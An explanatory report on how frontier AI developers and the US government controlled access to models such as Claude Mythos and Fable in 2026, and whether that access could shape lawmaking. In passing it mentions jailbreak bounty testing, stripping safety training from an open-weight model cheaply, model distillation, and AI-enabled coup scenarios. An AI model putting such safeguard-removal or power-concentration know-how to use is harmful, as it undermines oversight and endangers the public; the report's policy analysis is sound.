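# Control of access to frontier AI and influence over legislation

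## How access to AI models is controlled and why lawmaking could depend on it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at least as capable as the best available at the time. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build such models, and each decides who may use its models, when, for what purposes and at what level of capability. Since 2026 the US government has also taken part in these decisions, under an executive order that set up a review of some models before release. This power is called access control, and a company or government body that exercises it is called a gatekeeper.

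Most restrictions on access exist to keep dangerous skills away from hackers and would-be makers of biological weapons, but they could also affect politics. Lawmaking depends on research, drafting and argument, and frontier models produce all three cheaply. If whoever controls access can give some people a much better model than others, those people may gain an advantage in shaping the law, including the law on AI.

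### How a model reaches its users

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that does nothing until a computer runs it. Control of access depends mainly on where that file is stored. While it stays on computers the provider controls, every request passes through them, so the provider can filter, record, charge for or refuse any request. Once someone else has a copy, they can run it without the provider being able to do any of these things.

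*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access to AI models: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. An API is an interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a model that stays on the provider's side. Five situations, including API access, cover most of what matters for politics.

| Form of access | What the provider can limit | What it can watch | What it can revoke |
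|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use by the developer's staff | Nearly everything, by job or project | All use, if it keeps logs | Any employee's access |
| Selected partners | Who joins, for which tasks, with which safeguards | Requests and answers, within the contract | A partner's place in the programme |
| API | Topics, volume, price, eligible customers | Requests and answers, within the contract | An account, or the model itself |
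| Consumer app | Topics, volume, features, subscription level | Conversations, under the privacy terms | An account, or the model itself |
| Open weights | Only what the licence says, and only by legal action | Nothing on other people's machines | Nothing that users have already downloaded |

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, points out that companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, and that employees get versions with few safety restrictions. Outsiders may not know how capable those versions are.

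The next group is trusted partners, organisations that a developer chooses to use a model before the public or instead of the public. In 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos first to a group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. Such programmes can have several levels of access. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers for vetted security professionals, who face fewer blocks than ordinary customers.

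A provider that offers a model through an API or an app can weaken it on selected topics. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, separate AI systems screened the requests. Anything they flagged as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user was notified. More than 95% of sessions stayed entirely on Fable 5. In those sessions, Anthropic reported, it performed effectively as well as the restricted Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model. Restricting a model's hacking skills therefore need not limit its use in legislative work, and a lobbyist drafting a pipeline bill would probably have noticed no difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic used the same arrangement in November, offering Fable to all users and Mythos to organisations that apply with a purpose in cybersecurity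 or biomedical research (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

Monitoring can also leave an AI company holding its customers' political plans. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* describes a rule, in force since 9 June 2026, that the company keeps prompts and outputs from its strongest models for 30 days on every platform that offers them. The rule applies even to organisations whose earlier terms allowed no data to be kept. Anthropic says that it will use the data only for safety, will not train on it and will log every time a person views it. Still, a trade association that used such a model to plan a campaign against AI regulation would leave a month of strategy papers with a company that has a stake in the outcome. Popular AI (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*, relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic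 planned to let business customers hold the mandatory copy in their own cloud storage. That would ease this worry, though the copy would still exist.

Providers also withdraw access they have already granted. Anthropic suspended both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after their launch and later restored them, and customers who relied on either model had to wait or switch. Scarce computing capacity can also limit access, even when the provider has no policy of restricting it. Anthropic included Fable 5 in its paid subscriptions for the first two weeks and planned to charge for it separately after that until it had spare capacity.

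The provider of an open-weight model can't control access to it after release, because anyone can download the parameters and run them. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, count this as a danger, since nobody can retract a bad release and regulators can no longer track who uses the model. They also warn that overly restrictive access rules can centralise decisions over advanced AI in too few hands. Someone who fears that centralisation would see an irrevocable release as an advantage.

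Kembery and colleagues replace "open" and "closed" with a more exact description of access, which divides each access decision into three parts. The model aspect is what is shared, such as the weights, code, training data or outputs. The access style is what a user may do with it: sample answers, inspect the workings, fine-tune the model (train it further on new data) or modify it. The access group is the people who get this permission. Kembery and colleagues are wary of treating access as a single scale from less to more, because extra access of one kind may not help with a given purpose. For example, sampling text from a strong model is probably most of what a lobbyist needs, and a right to inspect the weights would add little.

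Permission to use a model is only part of access. *Beyond Release* (2025) adds resourcing (whether people can afford a system), usability (whether they can operate it) and utility (whether they get something of value from it). For ordinary drafting, price seems to be the smallest of these obstacles. Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens (word fragments), so a 10,000-word briefing costs less than a dollar, not counting repeated drafts and the model's reasoning. Lack of expertise is a harder problem, as when a tenants' union has an account but nobody who knows how a legislative committee works.

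### How outsiders shape law

People outside a legislature influence law in roughly four ways. They supply information, such as what a rule would cost a hospital. They draft text, from amendments to floor speeches. They persuade legislators, either directly or by getting constituents to pressure them. And they spend money, above all on campaigns.

Theories of lobbying long explained it as either buying votes or persuading legislators. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) thought that both accounts fitted the facts badly. If contributions buy votes, the price is oddly low. One careful study they cite estimated that buying a vote took $180 in extra contributions during the 1985 US farm bill and $130 during the 1990 one. No one can enforce such a bargain, either. If lobbying is persuasion, lobbyists should spend their time on undecided legislators, but studies repeatedly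 found that they mostly visited those who already agreed with them.

Their own explanation is that lobbying is mainly a "legislative subsidy" of research, drafting and political intelligence, which lobbyists give to lawmakers who already share their aims. The theory starts from the fact that members of Congress have to work to influence policy, but have too little time and staff for the many issues they care about, some more than others. Lobbyists care about only a few issues and know them well. When a lobbyist gives a friendly office an analysis, a count of likely votes or a finished amendment, the office can do more, even though nobody's opinion changes.

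In the formal version a legislator divides a fixed amount of effort between the lobbyist's issue, A, and everything else, O, so as to maximise

U = (O^ρ + (wA)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where w is the weight the legislator puts on the issue. The parameter ρ sets how readily the legislator trades progress on one thing for progress on another, and σ = 1/(1 − ρ) measures that readiness. Let I₀ be the office's total effort before any help, A₀ and O₀ its starting progress on each side, and r the progress that a unit of effort on A yields. If the lobbyist's help comes with no strings, each unit of it raises A by A₀/I₀. If the help works only when the office puts in time of its own, which Hall and Deardorff think is the usual case, each unit raises A by A₀/I₀ + rσ(O₀/I₀).

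Suppose an office has 100 hours, spends 20 of them on pipeline safety, and r is 1. A free hour from a lobbyist adds only 0.2 hours' worth of progress on pipelines, because the legislator uses most of the time saved for other things. An hour of help that the office must match adds about 0.6 hours' worth if σ is 0.5, and about 1.8 if σ is 2. When σ is 2, the lobbyist gains more progress than the hour given, because the legislator moves staff onto pipelines from some other subject. This hurts people who care about that other subject, and they probably never find out.

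The theory predicts that lobbyists will help their strongest and most productive allies, ignore their enemies and seldom approach uncommitted legislators. It also explains why legislators' offices welcome public-interest groups that have no campaign money to offer. Hall and Deardorff allow that lobbyists may also persuade a legislator, but only when the legislator has a weak preference, a public vote will settle the matter and the result is in doubt, a combination they think is fairly rare. They conclude, uncomfortably for democracy, that even when no legislator does anything corrupt, legislators' effort drifts towards the groups that can afford to subsidise it, which are mostly business groups.

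This account of lobbying long predates chatbots, but it applies directly to AI. If lobbying works by supplying legislators with expert labour, a machine that provides such labour for almost nothing should matter more than one that writes slightly more moving letters. A group with such a machine could support more allies on more bills.

The same theory also gives reasons for doubt. A legislator whose own staff have a good model is less short of time and needs lobbyists less. Small groups gain labour they could never have paid for. Matched help uses up staff time, so an office can use only a limited amount of it, whatever the price. And part of the subsidy is hard to automate, such as a reliable list of wavering members, which depends on conversations and trust that a better model does not supply.

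### The fear of exclusive access

The most serious worry about unequal access to AI is that someone could use it to seize a state. Forethought argues that this risk is fairly low when capabilities are widely shared, because people who all have powerful AI can keep one another in check. The danger arises when a few people have far better AI than everyone else, and the report gives reasons to expect such a gap.

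Several factors could reduce the number of frontier AI developers. Training costs keep rising, which drives out smaller competitors. A company whose AI can do AI research may pull away from its rivals, since each improvement speeds up the next one. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, rates such feedback loops as fairly likely. A government might merge the leading projects for national security. Whoever is ahead can try to stay there by buying up chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or even sabotaging them.

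Access could also narrow inside a leading project. Developers will restrict their models' most dangerous capabilities, for good reasons, but chief executives and heads of state may be able to demand exemptions. Researchers who now need the best models for their jobs would lose that access if AI took over the jobs. A handful of people might eventually command a huge workforce of AI systems whose abilities nobody outside the project could gauge. According to Forethought, a political leader could use such a workforce to win elections by large margins, target disinformation, build alliances, exploit loopholes and dismantle checks on power while keeping plausible deniability.

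Anthropic's 2026 releases match half of this forecast. The company withheld hacking and biology skills from the public, but it sold the same model's general ability to write, analyse and plan to anyone who would pay. Forethought had expected developers to hold back superhuman strategy and persuasion as well. Nothing in the 2026 releases shows this happening, but it still could, since models may not yet be capable enough for a company to want to withhold those skills.

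A coup is also far more extreme than a lobbying advantage. Forethought describes an illegal seizure of power using AI that surpasses the best human experts at things like strategic planning and weapons development. In April 2025 it judged such AI to be far beyond existing systems. A lobbying advantage is unequal influence within a working democracy, where elections and courts still function and everyone involved may be obeying the law. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, counts concentration as extreme only if AI lets a small group acquire power, the group uses it to severely disempower most people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. A bank that used a better model to get a favourable clause into a finance bill would meet at most the first condition.

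Forethought concedes that some misuse of AI on the way to a coup is continuous with legal activities such as lobbying. A monitoring system that looks for plots would have little reason to flag a well-argued amendment. Coups and lobbying also share a mechanism, since both depend on an advantage over other people rather than on the absolute quality of anyone's AI. But they differ in scale, so evidence that AI could one day help somebody overthrow a government is of very little use in judging whether this year's best model helps win more amendments than last year's.

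Lovén (2026) argues in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* that equal votes rest on the assumption that citizens bring roughly equal cognitive capacity to a collective decision. Once everyone relies on AI for advice, that capacity depends on which model a person can run, who trained it and on what data, so access to frontier models becomes, in Lovén's words, "a gating factor on effective political participation".

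This opinion piece offers no data, and its premise is doubtful. Citizens have never had equal capacity to deal with a tax bill, since some have always had lawyers. The usual case for equal votes is that people count equally, whatever their talents. A weaker claim is still defensible, which is that a gap in AI could widen the differences that money and education have already made.

The rest of Lovén's essay also weakens the gating claim. Its main thesis is that AI makes competent-looking judgment abundant, so checked facts, known origins and legitimacy become scarce. If that is right, another polished memo is of little use to a legislator, and whoever the legislator already trusts has the advantage. Hall and Deardorff saw the same thing in Washington two decades earlier. People with a reputation for shading the truth could lose access, and credible research was the main asset of citizens'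 groups.

### An argument in four steps

The milder worry becomes testable as a chain of claims:

1. A gatekeeper can choose who gets the strongest AI.
2. The access gap, meaning the difference in capability or in months between the AI of favoured users and everyone else's, is large and lasts long enough to matter.
3. Better AI yields more influence over law.
4. Those who gain influence use it to keep control of access.

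A gatekeeper's power to choose who uses the best AI models depends on competition, because a company's refusal has little effect if the customer can quickly buy an equally good model from a rival. The claim that gatekeepers have this power gains support wherever a company or government has kept a particular class of users from the best available model and no substitute existed. Equivalent rival models, resellers and downloadable models all weaken the claim. Several companies with different customers and rules do not act as a single gatekeeper unless a government coordinates them.

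The claim that lawmaking could depend on access to AI models requires that restricted models be substantially better at political work. A large lead at finding software flaws is not evidence of a lead at drafting statutes. How long the lead lasts matters as much as the quality of the model. A two-month head start could decide a fight over an amendment that surfaces in the last week of a session, but it would be worth little on a bill that takes three years. The claim would be weaker if new models were released to the public early, or if tests showed that older models handle legislative tasks equally well. The lead is hard to measure because the company that controls access also controls much of the evidence. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three things outside testers need from a developer: access to the model, information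 about it and enough time. If a company grants little of these, outsiders have to guess how large its lead is.

The argument that access to AI brings influence over legislation requires advocates with stronger AI to outperform those with weaker AI. Advocates with AI may well outperform those without it, but that is not enough to support the argument. Experiments on bargaining and persuasion can compare stronger and weaker AI directly, though in conditions unlike those of real legislatures. AI-written passages in enacted law would be more relevant evidence, but their presence would not show that they changed the outcome. Wealth makes the effect of AI hard to isolate, since rich organisations can buy the best tools and were winning before the tools existed. The best evidence would come from a change in access unrelated to politics, such as a sudden suspension that affected some lobbying firms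 but not others. The link is weak if legislators discount machine-written material, or if opponents with cheaper models do just as well.

The last step in the argument is that gatekeepers use the influence they gain through better AI to keep their control. A case in which such influence helped to secure a lasting rule that shut others out would support this. Lobbying by AI companies isn't enough, because they lobby with ordinary money and ordinary lobbyists and might have won without the AI. Evidence against this step would include gatekeepers pressing for wider access or for tighter oversight of themselves, or lobbying for closure and losing. The favoured users may also want something different from the gatekeeper. A bank with privileged access, for example, may like its head start over other banks but resent depending on a single AI company. If only this last step fails, the result is an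 unfair advantage of a familiar kind, which voters, courts or a rival company can still undo.

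## Claude Mythos: a company decides who may use its strongest model

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. Mythos could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists some of the flaws the company's staff had found with it in a few weeks. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it. Another had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video tool, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

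Anthropic attributes Mythos's hacking ability to the model's general strength in coding and reasoning. By holding Mythos back because of that ability, the company also held back its best general-purpose model. It released a public version nine weeks later.

### Who got access

Through its Project Glasswing programme, Anthropic gave Mythos to organisations it chose. Eleven joined at the launch: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom, the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, without naming them in the announcement, and set aside up to $100 million in free use.

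The April criterion was loose, since many organisations maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, gave a more exact one. It announced about 150 additional organisations in more than 15 countries, all with code that an attacker could use to do catastrophic damage. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet security requirements before getting the model. But Anthropic made the estimates itself, and Defense One (2026) described the distribution as a non-public process, so an organisation left off the list could not easily learn why.

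The list doesn't look like a reward for political friends, since Google competes directly with Anthropic and still got Mythos. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude through their clouds, and JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners. Companies whose software many people depend on also tend to have large lobbying operations, so a criterion that ignores politics can still favour the politically strong.

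### Governments in the queue

Public bodies were not guaranteed early access. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the top US cyber defence agency, had no access two weeks after the launch, although some other US agencies were already using the model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In June, Defense One relayed a report that CISA would soon get access. The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, got to try Mythos early, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*.

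The European Union waited longest. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was not in the first group given access. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Anthropic declined an invitation to discuss Mythos with ENISA and members of the European Parliament, citing short notice. The European Central Bank then called in euro-area banks, because Mythos had found flaws in financial software that many of them used. Finance ministers and the European Commission, the EU's executive, also pressed Anthropic, and The Next Web thought the combined pressure had probably changed its position. By 1 June Anthropic had decided to make ENISA the first EU body with access, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited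 a Financial Times report that NATO also got access.

Another three months passed before ENISA could use the model. The two sides had to agree on a secure way for Europeans to use it, according to a source quoted in Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. They also had to settle how far an American company could see into EU systems when European officials used its product. US export controls then became a further obstacle. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that the invitation had not yet led to access, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). ENISA was testing Mythos 5 in September, as a Commission spokesperson confirmed in The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. By then Anthropic had a newer version, 5.1, which ENISA did not have, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity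 agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

Both agencies waited for access, but neither account describes a formal refusal. Anthropic caused only part of the delay, since the White House also objected to wider access. Still, in April a private company decided which public authorities could examine a serious threat to their own systems, and for several weeks those authorities did not include the leading cyber agencies of the United States and the EU.

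This gave the company some political weight before anyone had used Mythos to write a memo. Axios reported in *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) that in mid-April the White House was negotiating with Anthropic over using the model in federal agencies while other officials were trying to blacklist the company as a supply-chain risk. None of these reports suggests that Anthropic asked for a favourable law in return for access, but a company that controls something governments badly want can get a meeting more easily, even with officials who dislike it.

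### OpenAI's version, and the move to two levels of safeguards

OpenAI soon had a comparable model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, and restricted it too. In *Cut Off*, Leicht describes the disappointment of people who had expected a wide release and instead got Daybreak, another limited programme. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), OpenAI vetted security researchers and organisations and gave those it approved a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails for finding bugs, studying malware and analysing attacks.

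While ENISA was waiting for Mythos, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model and started contacting member states. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led these talks for OpenAI, said the aim was to help Europe's institutions and utilities defend themselves. The offer was also good marketing for OpenAI. It made the EU less dependent on Anthropic's decision, but the Commission kept asking for Mythos, so it presumably didn't regard the two models as interchangeable.

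In June Anthropic adopted a similar two-level arrangement with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 2 June the company wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities, and that to its knowledge no other developer had either. Only a week later, on 9 June, it launched Fable 5 and called the model's safeguards robust enough for such a release. Testers in an outside bug bounty had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably defeats the safeguards, although the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short trial. Perhaps Anthropic finished the work that week, but an outsider who had planned around the 2 June statement would still have been badly wrong by 9 June.

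Anthropic kept the same split in September, when it offered Mythos 5.1 only through its trusted-access programmes (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the arrangement), and again in November with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. In between, the company replaced its private list of partners with an application process. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the current terms:

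| Tier | Who can apply | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations that test systems by attacking them | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to attack-test critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None |

Independent researchers can now apply for a model that only about 50 organisations had in April, if they have a government identity document and a plausible account of their security work. The programme relaxes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a lobbying firm would gain nothing from joining. Anthropic and the US government review applicants for the top tier together, so the government also has a say in who gets access.

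### The security case for restricting access

The argument for restriction depends mainly on timing. Finding a flaw with a model is now faster than checking it, telling the software's maintainers, writing a fix and getting people to install it. If everyone received a model like Mythos on the same day, attackers and defenders would find the same flaws at the same time, but defenders would have more left to do. A head start lets defenders finish some of that work first. By June, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

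Many of the benefits also reach people outside the programme, because a repair to Linux protects everyone who installs it. Cyber defence differs most from politics in this respect, since a bank's competitors benefit when it uses its head start to patch shared software but not when it uses it to lobby.

The head start can't last, and Anthropic accounts for this in its argument. In June the company expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes a draft post that Anthropic accidentally leaked, which predicted a wave of models that would far outpace defenders. On this view, a restriction gives people time to make repairs and build safeguards, and there is no reason to keep it once both are ready.

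Another reason to keep the circle small at first is that each outsider with access is a possible leak. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts to list the dangers of letting outside evaluators into closed models, including theft of the model, copying of its abilities, stolen login details and access that continues after it should have ended. The paper covers evaluators, but a Glasswing partner's credentials can be stolen just as easily. Google supported the project and has an interest in its findings. Still, Hurel and colleagues also report that caution leaves evaluators without the information they need to judge a model.

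Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, turn the security case into a general rule that the more capable, autonomous and potentially harmful a system is, the fewer people should have it and the more conditions they should meet. In the lowest of their three proposed tiers, small teaching models would be open to everyone, including anonymous users. Researchers and businesses would get stronger models, with identity checks and monitoring that increase with capability. Only vetted organisations with a legitimate need would get frontier models, and the operator would log what they did. A regulator would score each system on capability, autonomy, the stakes of the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record. The highest tier indicated by any score would apply.

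The scheme works only while frontier models stay on the operator's computers. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a downloadable Llama 2 model with less than $200 of computing.

Toh and Jain's rule would restrict far more than Anthropic does. Anthropic blocks topics, while their rule would put the whole model in the restricted tier if it had advanced reasoning or planning skills, or could run for long periods with little supervision. Fable 5.2 would almost certainly qualify, because it works for days on its own and can direct more than a thousand subordinate AI agents. A tenants' union that can now buy Fable 5.2 would have to persuade someone that it had a legitimate need. The worry about politics is much stronger under this rule than under the 2026 releases, because the rule would restrict the same skills that lobbyists and campaigners use.

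### Picking winners

The usual objection is that AI companies are choosing winners in other industries. Security firms used to compete on talent and data, and now they also compete on whether Anthropic or OpenAI has given them access. Axios reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos. The article also points to a commercial motive, since selective access lets both companies charge for dangerous abilities while keeping them from criminals, and both are considering selling shares to the public.

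Those who control access are also not accountable to the applicants they reject. Under the current rules, Anthropic may narrow or withdraw a customer's access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply to the same company after seven days.

Anthropic replies that the arrangement was a stopgap. It said from the start that it wanted to give all its users models of this class once it had the safeguards, and it suggested that an independent body of companies and public agencies might take over the wider security work in the medium term. It also promised to share what it learned so that organisations outside the programme would benefit. In June, when about 200 organisations had Mythos, it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

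Much of this reply has held up. The public quickly got access to most of the model's abilities, individuals can now apply for Mythos, and the published criteria are detailed enough for applicants to know what documents to send. The promise of independence has held up less well. By the autumn Anthropic was still deciding most applications itself, and the only outside party with a stated role was the US government. Someone can accept the whole security case and still want another party to decide who gets access. Toh and Jain want tighter restrictions than Anthropic does, but they think developers shouldn't be the ones to set them.

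### Whether access will keep narrowing

Leicht thinks Mythos was an early sign of lasting scarcity in access to strong models, for three reasons that reinforce one another. Developers will restrict these models to prevent misuse and to stop rivals from training cheaper copies on their outputs. Computing power is too short to serve every customer. And once the US government has a say over releases, it may use that power for trade or diplomatic leverage. Leicht expects a new model to go first to security agencies, then to trusted American firms, and then to companies that can afford the lawyers and lobbyists to qualify. Everyone else would get a limited product, and would get unrestricted use only when the next generation was already lined up for release.

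Events since then have partly supported this. The government did intervene, and organisations got Mythos in roughly the order Leicht describes, with large American firms among the first. But the limited product turned out to be very good. Prices also fell, whereas Leicht argued that frontier capability keeps getting more expensive. Glasswing partners were due to pay $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview once their free credits ran out, and Mythos 5.2 costs $40. The price per token isn't the price of a finished job, since a model that reasons for longer uses more tokens, but a drop of two-thirds is hard to reconcile with growing scarcity.

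The test scores in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* help to show what a person without privileged access is missing. On a test of scientific research tasks Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The gap between versions is much larger. Three of the tests resemble office work, and on these the page compares Fable 5.2 with its predecessor from September and with other models:

| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Carbon | GPT-6 Astra |
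|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | 31.4% | 51.4% | 42.5% | 53.9% | 41.4% |
| Knowledge work (AA-Briefcase) | 61.5% | 66.1% | 61.2% | 61.8% | 52.0% |
| Freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | 17.9% | 41.3% | 21.3% | not given | 20.8% |

None of these tests involves drafting a bill or counting votes, and Anthropic chose which results to publish. In the published results, a user loses far more by being one version behind than by being in the wrong tier, though how much depends on the work. On freelance projects, the score more than doubled in two months. On knowledge work, which is probably the closest to writing a policy briefing, the lead is only a few points, and the cheaper Opus 5.5 is slightly ahead when the same test is scored another way. Google's model does best on business workflows.

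### The developer as its own first user

If the version matters more than the tier, the developer's own staff are the best-placed users, because they get the next version before any partner does. Anthropic's employees had used Mythos Preview for at least a few weeks before the April announcement. The public got Fable 5 nine weeks after that announcement, so employees were roughly three months ahead. They also used Fable 5.2 before its release, for software migrations that Anthropic says would otherwise have been infeasible. Developers rarely publish when employees start using a model, so outsiders usually have to infer the lag from remarks like these.

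A delay of the same length may also now leave outsiders further behind. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. At that pace, a three-month delay leaves outsiders as far behind as a six-month delay used to.

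That figure is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the tests are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. At the low end, the value of the lag has hardly changed. METR also could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, saying that it could help competitors. Even informed readers can disagree about the same material. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold, which Anthropic had not concluded.

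As far as is known, Anthropic's staff use their early access mostly for engineering. The Decoder reported that Claude writes more than 90% of the company's code, and that in April 2026 it delivered over 800 fixes that an engineer estimated would have taken a person four years. There is no public evidence that Anthropic, OpenAI or any other developer has used an unreleased model for its own lobbying.

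That is less reassuring than it sounds, because nobody seems to have checked. METR had more access than almost any other outsider, but it was studying research and development. If a company's engineers use a new model every day, its policy team has probably used it too. Even so, editing a briefing with a model that will be released a month later falls well short of a decisive advantage, especially since models already on sale do nearly as well at that kind of work.

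The case is good evidence that a gatekeeper can choose who gets the strongest AI. Anthropic did so for a few weeks in spring 2026, and even governments had to ask for access. The case is much weaker evidence that the gap between those with and without access is large and lasting in lawmaking. Anthropic chose its partners for cyber defence, and the clearest measured gaps are in cybersecurity. Any political advantage for those partners is inferred from their having a better general-purpose model for nine weeks. The inference is stronger for the developer itself, which is ahead again each time it trains a new version.

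## The US government's control over model releases in 2026

Anthropic chose the first users of Mythos Preview on its own. Around the end of April 2026, the White House objected to the company's plan to give the model to another 70 organisations. Officials cited national security. They also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing Mythos users and the government, so they were partly protecting the government's own access as a customer. By 2 June Anthropic had announced about 150 more organisations, which means the objection delayed wider access by about a month at most.

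The administration had wanted to be as hands-off as possible on AI, but *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (Axios, 2026) described that stance as breaking down. Over the next three months the government forced two models off the market, had a third released in stages, and wrote rules for reviewing new models, then kept the finished rules secret.

### An order that denies creating a licence

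President Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May, with the heads of five technology companies invited to watch. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already in the air. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a technology investor and formerly Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had phoned the president that morning. Sacks reportedly told him the industry worried that a "voluntary" review would become a licensing system and slow American companies down. The plan at that stage gave the government up to 90 days with a model before release, and the order that Trump signed on 2 June gave it 30. Sacks had the most visible success of anyone who tried to influence this policy, and his influence did not depend on having a frontier model.

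Most of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is about defending government computers, but section 3 covers new models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, uses a classified test of a model's hacking ability to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. Taking part is voluntary, and the section states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

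The 30 days are the government's head start over the trusted partners. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order doesn't define a trusted partner or set a deadline for giving anyone else the model, so the partners' early access has no time limit. The order gives only the purpose of early access, which is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure.

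The test measures hacking, but a company that follows the procedure holds back the whole model, including its ability to draft a bill. Anthropic's arrangement from June onwards was narrower, because it sent only risky requests to a weaker model. The government has not published the rules that would determine whether it accepts that kind of arrangement.

### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

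Ten days after the signing, the government used a much stronger power. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had launched the models three days earlier, and someone had reported a weakness in Fable's safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Anthropic took both models offline for everyone, including Americans, presumably because it had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

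The order's provision against creating a licence did not stop the Commerce Department from requiring one, because it only limits what section 3 authorises. Another section preserves the powers departments already have by law, and the Commerce Department has wide powers over exports. The department used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. The department doesn't have to publish a rule or invite comments first. The public could read this letter only because Bloomberg published it four days later.

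The letter's legal basis was shaky. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in particular countries, such as Russia and China, but covered foreigners of every nationality and named no such use. Answering a prompt also may not be an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as one, but only if it is a "release" of the technology. Fable's users see its answers but not its weights or code, and the department said in 2016 that potential access is not a release.

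The department could reply that a rival can train a copy of a model on enough of its answers, a technique called distillation. The essay doubts that this argument would succeed, because export rules exempt compiled software from the same category even though engineers can partly reconstruct the original code from it. Legion Legaltech, a company, sued on 23 June. The government lifted the restrictions a week later, so the legally doubtful letter had taken effect before anyone could expect a court to rule.

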